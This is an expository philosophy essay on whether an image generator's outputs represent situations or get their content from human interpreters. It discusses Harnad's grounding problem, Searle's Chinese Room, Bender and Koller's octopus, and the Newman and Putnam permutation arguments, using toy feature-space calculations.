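# Whether a machine's output can represent a situation, or whether people supply the connection to the world

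## What the question asks

A text-to-image generator is a computer program that takes a written description, called a prompt, and returns a picture to match it. If the prompt is "a red cup on a blue book", nearly everyone who looks at the picture sees a red cup resting on a blue book. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether the program has represented a situation or has only arranged colours and shapes that viewers connect to cups and books.

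A situation, in this sense, consists of things that have properties and stand in relations to one another, such as a red cup on a blue book. It may be actual or merely possible. A different relation between the same things makes a different situation, even if their properties stay the same, as when the blue book is on the red cup.

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols inside a computer could mean anything in themselves, apart from what people read into them. He called this the symbol grounding problem. Current systems compute with vectors, which are long lists of numbers, instead of symbols. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that the same problem arises for vectors. They seek to explain what connects a representation to the thing in the world that it is about, which they call referential grounding.

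### From prompt to pixels

*What the DAAM* (2022), a study of the image generator Stable Diffusion, lists three components of the generator. A language model turns the words of the prompt into vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers. A denoising network cleans up noisy images. An autoencoder compresses an image into a shorter list of numbers and can expand such a list back into pixels.

For the cup prompt, the program first converts the words to vectors. It then fills a compressed image with random numbers, which would look like static if displayed. The denoising network estimates the noise, removes some of it, and repeats the process on each result. *Vision-centric generative AI models* (2026) gives the usual number of passes as tens to hundreds per picture. Finally, the autoencoder expands the cleaned-up numbers into pixels.

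Cross-attention is the operation by which the prompt steers the passes. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) defines it as a weighted mix of the text vectors, in which each vector's weight depends on how strongly it correlates with the features of the emerging image. Roughly, the vector for "cup" gets more weight in a patch of the picture that has begun to look like a cup. If this works correctly, the vector for "red" also gets more weight in that patch, while the vector for "blue" gets more weight in the patch below instead.

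The network must be trained beforehand. Engineers add random noise to captioned images and adjust the network until it can predict that noise. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) gives this as the usual objective, in preference to predicting the clean image directly. The version of Stable Diffusion in *What the DAAM* has 1.1 billion adjustable numbers, and its developers trained it on five billion pairs of captions and images. Oddly, although the noise in training is added to a real picture, the program removes noise with no picture beneath it when a user asks for the cup.

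Many newer generators use a transformer, the type of network behind language models, as the denoiser. *DiTailed* (2026) describes a variant that learns straighter paths from noise to image and so needs fewer passes. A second family, which *LACON* (2026) discusses alongside diffusion models, skips the denoising and produces an image as a sequence of small coded pieces, much as a chatbot produces words. These differences matter little here. Both families turn words into numbers, do a great deal of arithmetic on them, and produce pixels, without any programmer entering a rule that cups have handles or that books lie flat.

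### Features and distance

A feature is a measurable property of the data that a model uses in its computation. The model usually encodes a feature as a direction or a position in a space of vectors, called the feature space. Inputs that the model treats as similar lie close together in this space.

A toy version needs only two numbers per item. Put a cat at (0, 0), a dog at (0, 1), a car at (3, 0) and a truck at (3, 1). The distance between two points (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) is the ordinary straight-line distance, √((x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²), which gives these values:

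| | cat | dog | car | truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **cat** (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3.16 |
| **dog** (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 3.16 | 3 |
| **car** (3, 0) | 3 | 3.16 | 0 | 1 |
| **truck** (3, 1) | 3.16 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The cat is three times as far from the car as from the dog, so cats count as more similar to dogs than to cars in this space. Directions carry information too. The steps from cat to dog and from car to truck are both (0, 1), and one might read that direction as "larger" and the horizontal one as "more like a vehicle". If a new photograph lands at (0.2, 0.9), it is 0.22 from the dog and 0.92 from the cat, so a program that uses the nearest neighbour's label will label it a dog.

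In a real model, training places the points, and the vectors have far more than two entries. In language models, as Coelho Mollo and Millière describe, words that occur in similar contexts end up with nearby vectors. Models that handle both images and text can learn by telling genuine pairs of pictures and captions from false ones. This training produces a single space in which a photograph of a red cup lies near the phrase "a red cup". Many image generators use the text encoder from a model of this kind, OpenAI's CLIP.

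### Vehicle, content and target

Philosophers distinguish a vehicle, the item that does the representing, from its content, which is what it represents as being the case. Here the vehicle is the pattern of pixels on the screen, and its content, if it has any, is that a red cup lies on a blue book. According to Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, a state has content if and only if it represents things as being a certain way, which means that it would be accurate under some condition. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, points out that people can use "vehicle" for a possible carrier of content without deciding which content it carries, or whether it carries any. This makes the word useful for discussing generated images, because whether they have content is in dispute.

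A representation's target is the thing in the world that it is about and that someone can check it against. The cup image may not have a target. If a user types the prompt on a whim, there is no particular cup for the image to depict accurately or inaccurately. That doesn't by itself mean the image lacks content. Martínez reports wide agreement among theorists that a representation's content can include things that don't exist. Hallucinations and beliefs about tree spirits are examples.

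Now suppose that the user types the same prompt because she wants to show a friend what is on her desk. The desk is the target. If the cup on the desk is green, then the image, if it represents anything, misrepresents the desk by showing a red cup. Misrepresenting the desk is different from failing to follow the prompt. The prompt is an instruction, so it has what Martínez calls imperative content, which is meant to get something done. An image with a red cup follows the instruction but gets the desk wrong, whereas one with a green cup would have departed from the instruction and, by luck, got the desk right.

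Cummins (1996), in *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes*, draws the same distinction using a chess program that records positions as a grid of squares and pieces. Late in a game, the program looks ahead and needs a grid for the position that a series of moves would lead to. It instead builds a grid for a different position, a stalemate, and so rejects a move on false grounds. The target is the position it needed to represent (Cummins lets a merely anticipated position count as one), and the content is the position the grid specifies. "Error lives in the gap between target and content," Cummins writes. If a representation's content determined its target, the two could never differ, and no mistake would be possible.

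This is why philosophers usually deny that a state has content if it cannot misrepresent. Martínez illustrates the problem with a toy theory that nobody has held, on which a state represents whatever causes it. A red wall and a white wall under a hidden red lamp can cause the same state in an observer. On this theory, the state means "a red wall, or a white wall in red light", which is true in both cases. The theory therefore implies that an observer fooled by the lamp has made no mistake, so it fails to explain representation.

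### Derived and original content

A triangular road sign with a bent arrow warns drivers of a bend because traffic authorities adopted it for that purpose and drivers know this. If the authorities reassigned the sign to mean "steep hill", the same painted metal would have different content. Content is derived when something has it only because people use or interpret that thing in a certain way. A driver's thought that the road bends ahead seems different, because nobody has to interpret the thought for it to be about the road. Philosophers call such content original, or intrinsic.

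*Intentionality* (Dennett and Haugeland, 1987) applies the distinction to machines. An encyclopedia has derived content. A computer that answers typed questions from the encyclopedia may make naive users feel that they are talking to someone, but on the usual view its answers still get their meaning from the people who built and use the system.

Their most detailed case is the coin checker in an American drinks machine. When someone inserts a quarter, the checker enters a state, Q, and accepts the coin. A slug of the right size and weight can also put it into Q, which people call a mistake. The owners then move the machine to Panama, where the checker can't distinguish some quarter-balboa coins from US quarters. The mechanism hasn't changed, but Q now counts as correct when someone inserts a quarter-balboa and as a mistake when someone inserts a US quarter. The owners' purposes, rather than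 anything inside the device, determine which coin Q is about, so this is a standard example of derived content.

Not everyone accepts the contrast that the example relies on. Dennett and Haugeland call the idea that no artifact could have content like ours a persuasive theme but "not really an argument", and they think the most promising approach denies that even thoughts have original content in the strong sense. Derived content is also still real content. The road sign does warn of a bend, and the cup image could likewise owe its content to people and still have content.

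### Three questions and two answers

"Has the machine represented a cup on a book?" can mean at least three things. It can mean "Does the image depict the situation?", and the answer depends on what makes any picture a picture of something. It can mean "Do the machine's internal states represent the situation?", where those states are the patterns of numbers that arise on the way from prompt to pixels. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) asks this about language models, namely how, if at all, vectors could be about things, properties, events or states of affairs in the world. It can also mean "Does the system understand the situation?" *Machine understanding*, by Chen, Grimm and colleagues, treats understanding as a relation between a system and some target, and different accounts define that relation differently.

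A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others. A loom that runs on punched cards can weave a good picture of a cup on a book, but the cards only control which threads rise, and no part of the loom stands for a cup. The loom's output therefore depicts something that its internal states do not represent. Cummins's chess program is the reverse case. Its grid represents positions on a board, but its output is a move, which is not a picture of anything.

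Representing something is not enough for understanding it either. The needle of a fuel gauge represents how full the tank is, and can misrepresent it when the float sticks, but nobody thinks the gauge understands fuel. In a later post on *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a language model's having internal states with content does not entail that it has a mind, is conscious or understands language.

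A person can understand a situation without producing a picture of it. Someone blindfolded who hears that a red cup is on a blue book understands the situation well enough to know that pulling the book away may spill the cup. Whether understanding requires an internal representation is more contested, because some of the accounts that Chen and colleagues survey define understanding by what a system can do and leave open what happens inside it.

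The wider question has two opposing answers. Jin (2025), in *The value of human and machine in machine-generated creative contents*, holds that generated texts and images remain in the model's "imaginary space" until people interpret them and thereby connect them to reality and human experience. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that a model's internal states can be about things in the world without anyone interpreting them, if the states carry information about those things and training preserved the states because they carry it.

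Jin's claim is chiefly about outputs, while Coelho Mollo and Millière start from internal states and extend their account to the outputs those states help produce, so the two positions do not directly conflict. Coelho Mollo and Millière also built their case on language models. They write that a model that takes in pixels still needs the right history of learning before its states represent anything beyond patterns of pixels, so their account does not by itself establish that the generator's drawing of the cup represents a situation.

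## The argument that people supply the link to the world

When Jin writes that generated images stay in an imaginary space until people interpret them, the claim continues a line of thought about computers that goes back at least to 1980. In its general form, the argument has four premises:

1. The machine operates only on features.
2. Relations among features do not settle what the features are about.
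3. Nothing in the machine's training or use settles it either.
4. People connect the output to the world when they write prompts and interpret results.

The conclusion is that whatever the output represents, it represents through people.

In the example of the cup on the book, the generator does arithmetic on lists of numbers to get from the prompt to the pixels. One direction in its feature space may correlate with redness in the training pictures, but its distances from other directions could be the same if it stood for something else. According to premise 3, neither training on photographs of real cups nor anything the program does when it runs supplies the missing link to the world. ("Use" here has to mean the machine's own operation, because premise 4 covers what people do with the output.) On this argument, the link comes from the person who types the prompt, looks at the result and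 sees a cup.

The first three premises imply only that the machine does not fix any content on its own, which is compatible with the image having no content at all. Premise 4 introduces people, but the conclusion still follows only if the machine and the people around it are the only possible sources of content.

### Jin's version

Jin describes three layers: reality and human experience at the bottom, language and art above them, and computational models at the top. Each upper layer imitates the one below it and represents it in abstract form. Photographs of cups and sentences about cups belong to the middle layer. The generator learned from these, so on this account it directly represents people's depictions of cups, and represents cups themselves only indirectly.

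Jin lists four properties of abstract representation. Irreducibility means that no representation of a complex phenomenon is complete, because compressing the phenomenon loses information. Valid representation means that a whole space of possible items represents its target if the items that span the space are already grounded in that target. Language and art meet this condition when people make works out of their own lives. A model meets it with respect to language and art if tests show that it has learned the distribution of its training data.

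A new item has symbolic authenticity if it results from a valid inference inside the space, one that follows the rules and assumptions that made the space a representation. It has grounding authenticity only if it also has an explicit connection to the target. Jin's central claim is that symbolic authenticity does not guarantee grounding authenticity. Jin compares this to putting theory into practice, where a plan that works in theory can fail because the theory left something out.

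Suppose the training pictures include red cups and blue books but never a red cup on a blue book. The generator may still produce one, with the cup upright and a plausible shadow beneath it. That would be a valid inference inside the space, but on Jin's account the picture has no connection to any real cup, or to anyone's experience of cups, until a person connects them. Jin calls this the groundlessness limit. It does not apply to human art because people both make the new works and interpret them.

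Jin argues that people "close the loop" at both ends without noticing their own part in it. Before anyone types a prompt, people have made, selected and labelled the training data, given feedback on the model's outputs and built their own knowledge into its design. Later, they draw on their experience to write prompts and relate the results back to it. Jin accepts that the models widen the range of texts and images people can explore, but says that calling the machine imaginative is an overclaim because human interpretation generates the meaning.

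Irreducibility does not quite establish this conclusion. If a representation leaves things out, some of the items inferred from it may match nothing in reality, but it can still be about something. When a bridge collapses even though its design worked on paper, the design was still about a bridge. Otherwise it could not have been wrong about how the bridge would behave. Similarly, an image that matches no actual cup might still have a red cup as its content. The gap between the two kinds of authenticity shows that generated images can be inaccurate or lack a target, but a separate argument is needed to show that they have no content of their own.

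The human work that goes into training can also support either side. If labelling and feedback connect a model's features to the world, that connection may already exist before anyone uses the model. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that fine-tuning on human feedback creates this connection in certain language models, which directly challenges premise 3.

### The room, the dictionary and the octopus

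The best-known precursor of the argument is the Chinese Room. Searle's example in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. If a story said that a man in a restaurant got a burned hamburger and stormed out without paying, the program could answer that the man had not eaten it. Enthusiasts concluded that the program understood the story.

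Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. He recognises the characters only by their shapes and uses the rules to work out which ones to hand back. The people outside call the batches a script, a story and questions, and they call what he hands back answers, but he doesn't know this. With a good enough rulebook, his answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese. Since he does everything a computer running a program does, Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding. He argues that any meaning a computer's symbols appear to have is in the minds of the people who program and use it.

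The room illustrates premise 1, because the man works on shapes much as the generator works on numbers. It also supports premise 2, because he can follow the rules forever without learning what the shapes stand for. Some critics proposed putting the computer inside a robot with a television camera. Searle replies that the man would just receive more characters, some of which happened to come from a camera. A defender of the four premises can treat an image's pixels the same way, as more characters.

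Still, the Chinese room is an argument about understanding. The characters have meanings, which Chinese speakers gave them, but the man doesn't know what they are. His ignorance therefore does not settle whether a system's internal states have content. As Coelho Mollo and Millière point out, Harnad asked that question without making the answer depend on whether the system understands anything.

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) imagines trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. An adult who speaks another language might manage it, as codebreakers have done with ancient scripts, by relying on that language and on knowledge of the world. A learner with no first language would go endlessly from one meaningless string to the next. Harnad compares a purely symbolic machine to this learner and calls any meaning in its symbols "parasitic on the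 meanings in our heads".

The dictionary is perhaps the clearest illustration of premise 2, since its definitions connect words only to other words. On premise 3, however, Harnad was optimistic. He was criticizing systems that manipulate arbitrary symbols by explicit rules, and he did not count neural networks among them. He proposed that a network might learn, from the patterns that fall on the retina, which features distinguish horses from everything else, and that these features could ground the word "horse". The features that an image generator learns from its training pictures look a little like the ones he had in mind.

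Harnad has since resisted that reading. According to *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026), he argued in 2024 that training on images as well as text only replaces the Chinese-Chinese dictionary with a Chinese-image one, and that this deepens the regress because the images are also statistical codes. This reply needs an explanation of why a pattern on a retina can connect symbols to the world when a pattern of pixels cannot.

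Bender and Koller (2020) apply the argument to language models in *Climbing towards NLU*. They define meaning as the relation between expressions and the communicative intents people can use them to evoke, and understanding as recovering the intent from the expression. They argue that text alone gives a system too little to learn this relation from, because it contains only the expressions.

In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages by telegraph. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It manages small talk well. Then A describes a coconut catapult she has invented. The octopus has never connected the words "coconut" and "rope" with actual objects, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B often said that in response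 to similarly worded messages. A may well accept the reply, but only because she alone gives it meaning. Finally, when a bear chases A and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus cannot help.

The catapult example supports premise 4, and the octopus's limited evidence supports premise 3. The bear example adds a prediction that a system with no link to the world will eventually reveal that it lacks one. Bender and Koller gave a version of A's plea to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and it replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models handle such requests sensibly, which counts against the prediction, although many of them have also been trained on images and human feedback, so they are no longer strictly comparable to the octopus. The claim about meaning does not depend on the prediction. If meaning requires communicative intents, a system that can't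 connect its words to any intent has not learned their meaning, however good its advice is.

The octopus is also a poor match for an image generator, because it learned only from messages, whereas the generator was trained on captions paired with pictures. Extending the argument to the generator requires a further claim, which Harnad made in 2024, that the pictures are the same kind of data as the text.

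### Brains also work on signals

When a person sees a cup, light from it reaches the retina, cells there turn the light into electrical signals, and the rest of the brain works only on those signals and on others that they set off. If the states of a system that operates only on features could not be about anything, then the person's sight of the cup would not be about anything either. So premise 1 proves too much, unless something else separates the brain from the machine.

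One problem is that premise 1 can be read in two ways. It could mean that the machine's computations respond only to the numerical properties of its states. That is true, but it doesn't separate the machine from the brain, because neurons also respond only to the electrical and chemical properties of their inputs. Or it could mean that the machine's features stand for nothing. That would separate the machine from the brain, but it assumes what the argument is supposed to prove.

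Searle faced this objection as a proposal to simulate a Chinese speaker's brain, neuron by neuron. He replied by imagining the man operating a system of water pipes instead of shuffling characters. The man uses an English rulebook to find which valves to turn, each connection corresponds to a synapse, and Chinese answers come out at the far end. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the pipes copy the formal pattern of the brain's activity but not its causal powers. He compares thought to lactation, which a computer can simulate without producing milk. In his view, brains differ from programs in what their biology can cause. He allows that Martians made of different stuff might also think, and calls that an empirical question.

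Searle's reply does not say which properties of neurons make thoughts be about things, so we cannot check whether a chip has them. He also assumes that representing is like getting wet, which a simulation does not reproduce. It may be more like adding, since a simulated adding machine produces real sums. Searle would answer that they are sums only for the people who read them, but this repeats premise 4, which can't be used to defend premise 1.

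His conclusion is also too narrow for the four-premise argument. He holds that no program is sufficient by itself, because the same program could run on water pipes, or on a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones. But a working image generator is a physical device as well as a program, and real cups, through cameras and training, are among the causes of its present state. Searle uses the robot case to argue that such causes add nothing, but his evidence is again that the man inside would not understand the characters. Premise 3 depends on whether such causes can give internal states content.

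In 1992 Searle took a different approach, remarking that "syntax is not intrinsic to physics" (quoted in *Not Cheating on the Turing Test*, 2022). On this view, a voltage in a chip counts as a symbol only because someone treats it as one, so even the machine's symbols depend on people. This would mean that the machine has even less of its own than premise 1 states. Yet the voltages in a computer running a generator cause some pixels to be red and others blue, whatever anyone calls them, and a theory of content could start from those causes instead of from symbols.

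### What interpretation shows

Premise 4 is almost certainly right about what people do. A user who wants to show a friend her desk chooses the desk as the target, and the friend takes the picture to be of that desk. But people interpret one another too. When a colleague says "The cup is on the book", the listener has to work out which cup and which book, though the colleague already had a particular cup and book in mind. Interpretation can give something content or reveal content it already had, and Premise 4 is consistent with either happening when people interpret a generated image.

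In *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts* (1990), the philosopher Daniel Dennett discusses the Antikythera mechanism, a complex set of ancient Greek bronze gears recovered from a shipwreck. It could have been a clock or the works of a moving statue, but it was almost certainly a model of the planets, because the periods of its wheels fit what people then knew about planetary motion. Modern scholars had to do a great deal of work to identify the mechanism, but their work didn't make it represent the planets. Its content may well derive from its makers.

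*AI and World Models* (2026) comes close to premise 4 when it places the intelligence of AI in the human interpretation of its outputs. It points out that people instinctively, and unreliably, ascribe beliefs and feelings to anything that can converse with them. This is a good reason not to treat the impression that a chatbot has a mind as strong evidence that it does. But the instinct's unreliability is not evidence that the machine's states lack content, because an unreliable instinct can still be right in a particular case.

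An output may even have content before anyone reads it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Grindrod applies a theory of the philosopher Ruth Millikan to language models. For Millikan, a linguistic form has truth conditions when it performs its function through a mapping between the form and some state of the world. Grindrod argues that language models produce words by exploiting such a mapping. The review objects that this would not justify ascribing mental properties to the models, because the theory is neutral on whether they perform the mapping intentionally. That seems right, but the objection is about the models' minds, and Grindrod's claim about their words could still be true.

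Premise 4 therefore supports the conclusion only if premises 2 and 3 have already ruled out the machine as a source of content.

### Whether any content is original

The conclusion also assumes that people's thoughts can be about things without being interpreted. If the image is about a cup only because a viewer interprets it, and the viewer's thought also needs an interpreter, the explanation never ends. Searle insists that people's thoughts don't need one. He argues that whether something has a mind cannot depend on the observer, since anyone could then treat people as mindless and hurricanes as having minds.

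Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, defends the distinction between original and derived content for current models. A person who thinks "There is a dog in the yard" is mistaken if there is no dog, and the thought means something to that person. Keshet argues that a thermometer that wrongly shows 22°C has malfunctioned but has not made a mistake, because the reading is about temperature only for those who made or use the device. He classes language models with the thermometer. He includes models that take in images, citing studies in which they neglected the visual input and described things that were not there. Those studies suggest that some outputs are only loosely connected to the image, but they do not show that the models' states lack content, since a state must have content to misrepresent anything.

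Keshet's standard is also demanding. He holds that a state has original content only if it is meaningful for the system that has it, which seems to require a subject with a point of view. An image generator presumably fails this test, and perhaps the early stages of human vision do too, since nobody is aware of them. The high standard makes sense for Keshet's topic, moral responsibility, but it is much less clear that a feature has to meet it to represent redness.

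Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, rejects the distinction for brains and machines alike. He starts from Searle's rulebook. A Chinese speaker can take on any of infinitely many multiplication problems, but the book has a finite number of pages, so it must contain a general method instead of a list of answers. Choi measures the difference with the ratio

I = log N / C,

where N is the number of independent outputs that a system can produce and C is the length of its complete description. A table of the 100 single-digit products takes about 700 bits and scores about 0.01, using logarithms to base 2, and larger tables score lower. With another 100 bits of rules for carrying, the same table can multiply numbers of any length. For two numbers of n digits each, log N is about 6.6n, so the score is about 0.83 at a hundred digits and rises without limit. Choi says that such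 a system knows its domain. He identifies intentionality with the existence of the short rule that the system applies again and again, whether it runs in silicon or in living tissue.

Choi fairly calls this a competing frame, not a refutation of Searle on Searle's own terms. On Choi's account, an output is correct only relative to a domain (1 + 1 = 0 is correct in some number systems), and meaning requires both the rule and the domain, so something must specify the domain. In arithmetic, the structure of the numbers may specify it. For pictures, an evaluator presumably would, and one of Choi's examples of an evaluator is a record of people's preferences. In that case, people would still help supply the meaning of the generator's output.

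Dennett argues against original content by questioning whether anything in an author's head could settle what an unclear text means. If investigators found a sentence there in the brain's own code, they would have one more text to interpret. Dennett once umpired a baseball game and jerked his thumb to signal "out" while shouting "safe". He could not say which he had meant, and he imagines a brain scan that shows both intentions.

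Dennett regards people as artifacts that natural selection designed to carry their genes. On his view, one finds out what a person's internal state is about by asking what it is for, as one would with a machine. Human content is then derived too, so the viewer and the generator no longer differ in this respect. Dennett adds that a robot's design may change in response to its surroundings in ways its builders did not foresee, and other people may then interpret its internal states better than the builders can.

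Critics object that natural selection is not a designer because it has no purposes and interprets nothing, so people cannot have inherited their content from it as a road sign gets its content from the traffic authorities. But if selection did produce states that are about things, then content can arise without an interpreter. Such content is original in the modest sense that it depends on nobody's interpretation, even if Dennett would not use the word. Training, like selection, preserves states because of what they do. Anyone who accepts this explanation of content in people therefore needs a reason to reject it for an image generator. Premise 3 implies that such a reason exists but does not include it.

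## Why an arrangement of features does not settle what it is about

Premise 2 of the argument is that relations among features do not settle what the features are about. A reader can check this by arithmetic in the toy space, which has only four points: a cat at (0, 0), a dog at (0, 1), a car at (3, 0) and a truck at (3, 1).

### Swapping the cat and the car

Replace the first coordinate x of every point with 3 − x and leave the second coordinate alone. The cat moves to (3, 0), where the car was, and the car moves to (0, 0). The dog and the truck trade places too. For any two points, the difference between the first coordinates becomes (3 − x₁) − (3 − x₂) = −(x₁ − x₂). The distance formula squares this difference, which removes the minus sign, so the distance stays the same. All six pairs confirm it:

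| Pair | Positions before | Positions after | Distance before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat, dog | (0, 0), (0, 1) | (3, 0), (3, 1) | 1 |
| cat, car | (0, 0), (3, 0) | (3, 0), (0, 0) | 3 |
| cat, truck | (0, 0), (3, 1) | (3, 0), (0, 1) | 3.16 |
| dog, car | (0, 1), (3, 0) | (3, 1), (0, 0) | 3.16 |
| dog, truck | (0, 1), (3, 1) | (3, 1), (0, 1) | 3 |
| car, truck | (3, 0), (3, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1) | 1 |

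Someone who has only the distances, without the names, can see two close pairs three units apart but cannot tell which pair is the animals. The program's behaviour doesn't help either, because the photograph that landed at (0.2, 0.9) moves to (2.8, 0.9), which is still 0.22 from the dog, so the program still labels it a dog.

Only four of the 24 ways to assign the four names to the four points reproduce the distances: the original, the swap of animals with vehicles, the swap of cat with dog and car with truck, and the combination of both swaps. Some of the other 20, for example, put the cat three units from the dog. A single label would be enough to identify the correct assignment among the four, since only one of them keeps the cat where it was.

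One might reply that the toy space is unrealistically symmetrical. If we add a bus at (3, 3), it is 2 from the truck, 3 from the car, 3.61 from the dog and 4.24 from the cat. The swap would now move the bus to (0, 3), where there is no animal. Only one assignment of the five names reproduces all the distances. Real feature spaces contain thousands of items in hundreds of dimensions or more, and are presumably even less symmetrical.

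This reply works only if we already know that the points stand for a cat, a dog, a car, a truck and a bus, and just have to find out which is which. Five villages could lie at the same distances from one another, in kilometres, and the arrangement would fit them as well as it fits the animals and vehicles. A lopsided arrangement can match a given set of things in only one way, but it doesn't determine which set to match it to.

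### Newman's objection

The general version of this problem is almost a century old. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell argued that we can know the structure of the physical world beyond our perceptions but nothing else about it. The mathematician Newman replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) that this would amount to knowing almost nothing.

Newman first defines sameness of structure. A set A with a relation R among its members has the same structure as a set B with a relation S if we can pair the members of A one to one with the members of B, so that two members of A stand in R exactly when their partners stand in S. His example is a group of people, some of whom are acquainted. If we draw a dot for each person and a line between the dots of any two who know each other, the drawing has the same structure as the group, even though people are nothing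 like dots and acquaintance is nothing like a line.

We can start with any structure, made up of a collection B and a relation S on its members, and any collection A with as many members as B. We choose any one-to-one pairing f between A and B, and define R as the relation that holds between a and a′ exactly when S holds between f(a) and f(a′). A then has the same structure under R as B has under S. The claim "there is some relation that gives the world this structure" is therefore true of every world that contains the right number of things, and we can learn only that number from it.

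The construction works for feature spaces too. We can pair the four points with a spoon, a candle, a shoe and a lemon, and define the "gap" between any two of these objects as the distance between their points. The distances in the feature space then match the gaps exactly. A structural correspondence, meaning a mapping under which relations among vehicles (here, the points) mirror relations among the things represented, always exists between a feature space and any equally large collection. The correspondence is informative only if someone or something has independently picked out the relation in the world, such as how similar two animals look.

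Dismissing "gap" as not a real relation does not solve the problem. Newman calls a relation fictitious if its only property is that it holds between the things it holds between, and he shows that banning such relations is not enough. Suppose that there are four events and that a map of their structure lets us name them a, α, β and γ. The relation "denoted by letters of different alphabets" connects a to each of the other three and connects none of those three to one another. This relation is trivial but not fictitious, and similar devices will generate any other structure. The defender must then exclude trivial relations in favour of important ones. Newman sees no way to compare the importance of relations when we know only which things they connect, so he concludes that we must know at least one relation directly. He proposes causal proximity.

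Russell conceded the point, though *The Analysis of Matter* may already have contained an answer to it. According to *Understanding Russell's Response to Newman*, Russell held that we perceive some relations, which gives structural claims enough empirical content to keep them from being trivial. Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, separates two readings of the dispute. If structural knowledge is only the knowledge that suitable relations exist, it tells us only how many objects there are. If it picks out the structure of the relations between the objects, it is far from trivial, but it still leaves out which objects they are. Premise 2 needs only the weaker result that structural knowledge leaves out which objects are involved. For example, a person who learned that four things form two visually similar pairs would have learned something about them,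 but not that one of the pairs is a cat and a dog.

### Putnam's permutation argument

Models learn from captions and other text as well as from similarities, but Hilary Putnam argued in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) that even the complete set of true sentences about cats could not settle what "cat" refers to.

An interpretation of a language assigns an object to each name, a set of objects to each predicate, such as "is a cat", and a set of pairs to each relation, such as "is on". Let π be a permutation of the objects, a rule that sends each object to an object so that every object is reached exactly once. We can use π to define a second interpretation. A name that referred to an object o now refers to π(o), and a predicate that applied to o now applies to π(o) instead. Pairs change in the same way. A sentence of the form "c is P" is true under the second interpretation exactly when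 it was true under the first, because π has been applied to both the name's referent and the predicate's set. Sentences with "not", "and" and "every" get their truth values from simpler ones, so every sentence in the language keeps its truth value, even though any name whose object π moves has a new referent.

Suppose π swaps a cat called Tibbles with a particular car and leaves everything else unchanged. "Tibbles" now refers to the car. "Is a cat" applies to the car and to every cat except Tibbles, and "purrs" changes in the same way. "Tibbles is a cat" and "Tibbles purrs" both remain true. Unlike the swap in the toy space, this argument needs no symmetry, because it reinterprets the relation words along with the names. Adding a bus or a billion more sentences does not block it.

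Putnam also extended the argument to what would be true in other possible circumstances. Abbott and Hauser (1995) summarize his example in *Realism, model theory, and linguistic semantics*. It uses two invented words, "cat\*" and "mat\*". In a world where some cat is on a mat and some cherry is on a tree, "cat\*" applies to cherries and "mat\*" to trees. In a world where a cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, the words apply to cats and mats. In all other worlds they apply to things, such as quarks, that make "A cat\* is on a mat\*" false. That sentence is therefore true in exactly the same possible worlds as "A cat is on a mat", though in many of those worlds it is about cherries.

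Putnam didn't think anyone is really unsure whether "cat" refers to cherries. As Abbott and Hauser explain, he meant the indeterminacy to reduce to absurdity a form of realism on which words correspond to a mind-independent world. One can reject his conclusion about realism and still accept the lesson for feature spaces, which is that the pattern of true sentences doesn't determine what the words refer to. If the words have determinate referents, something else must help determine them.

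### Natural things and conceptual roles

Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, proposes that the world helps determine what our words refer to. Of the countless classes of things, only a few have boundaries that match real differences in nature, and these are the most eligible to be referred to. Eligibility comes in degrees. An object made up of Lewis's coffee, the ink in his sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe is a poor candidate, but not an impossible one, since he refers to it. On this view, "cat" refers to cats, rather than to all the cats but one plus a car, because cats are a far more natural class.

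Putnam answers any such constraint by saying that the statement "words refer to natural classes" is just more theory, so a permutation can reinterpret "natural" along with everything else. Lewis replies that an interpretation has to satisfy the constraint itself, rather than make the statement of the constraint come out true. This seems right. Reinterpreting the word "rope" doesn't stop a rope from holding a boat to a pier.

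Naturalness rules out cat\* and the gaps between spoons and candles, but it is less help with the original swap between cats and cars, because both are reasonably natural classes. It also doesn't refute premise 2, because the naturalness of cats is a fact about cats, not about relations among features. Lewis's proposal does cast doubt on the step from premise 2 to the conclusion that people supply the link, since on his account what we say and think doesn't settle what we refer to.

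In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), the cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi and the AI researcher Felix Hill question whether reference matters as much as all this suggests. They defend a conceptual role theory, on which a concept's meaning lies mainly in its relations to other concepts. Words such as "justice" have no object to point to, and we can think about an aphid-sized accordion although none exists. Postage stamps could be made of glass or tracked online, and those of intelligent ants could consist of pheromones. Nobody has considered all these possible referents in advance, but they would all be stamps because the sender pays for them and attaches them to a letter so that someone will deliver it. Piantadosi and Hill regard reference as one optional aspect of a word's role, relevant to some concepts and not to others.

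They infer that one has to examine how a model's internal states relate to each other to tell what it means, because its training data and design alone are not enough. Text can teach a model these relations because people's concepts produced the text, much as measurements of the moon's motion can reveal gravity because gravity produced the motion. They compare language models with AlphaFold, a network that predicts protein shapes. Its training data included no zinc ions, but it often places the surrounding parts of a protein exactly where a zinc ion would require them to be.

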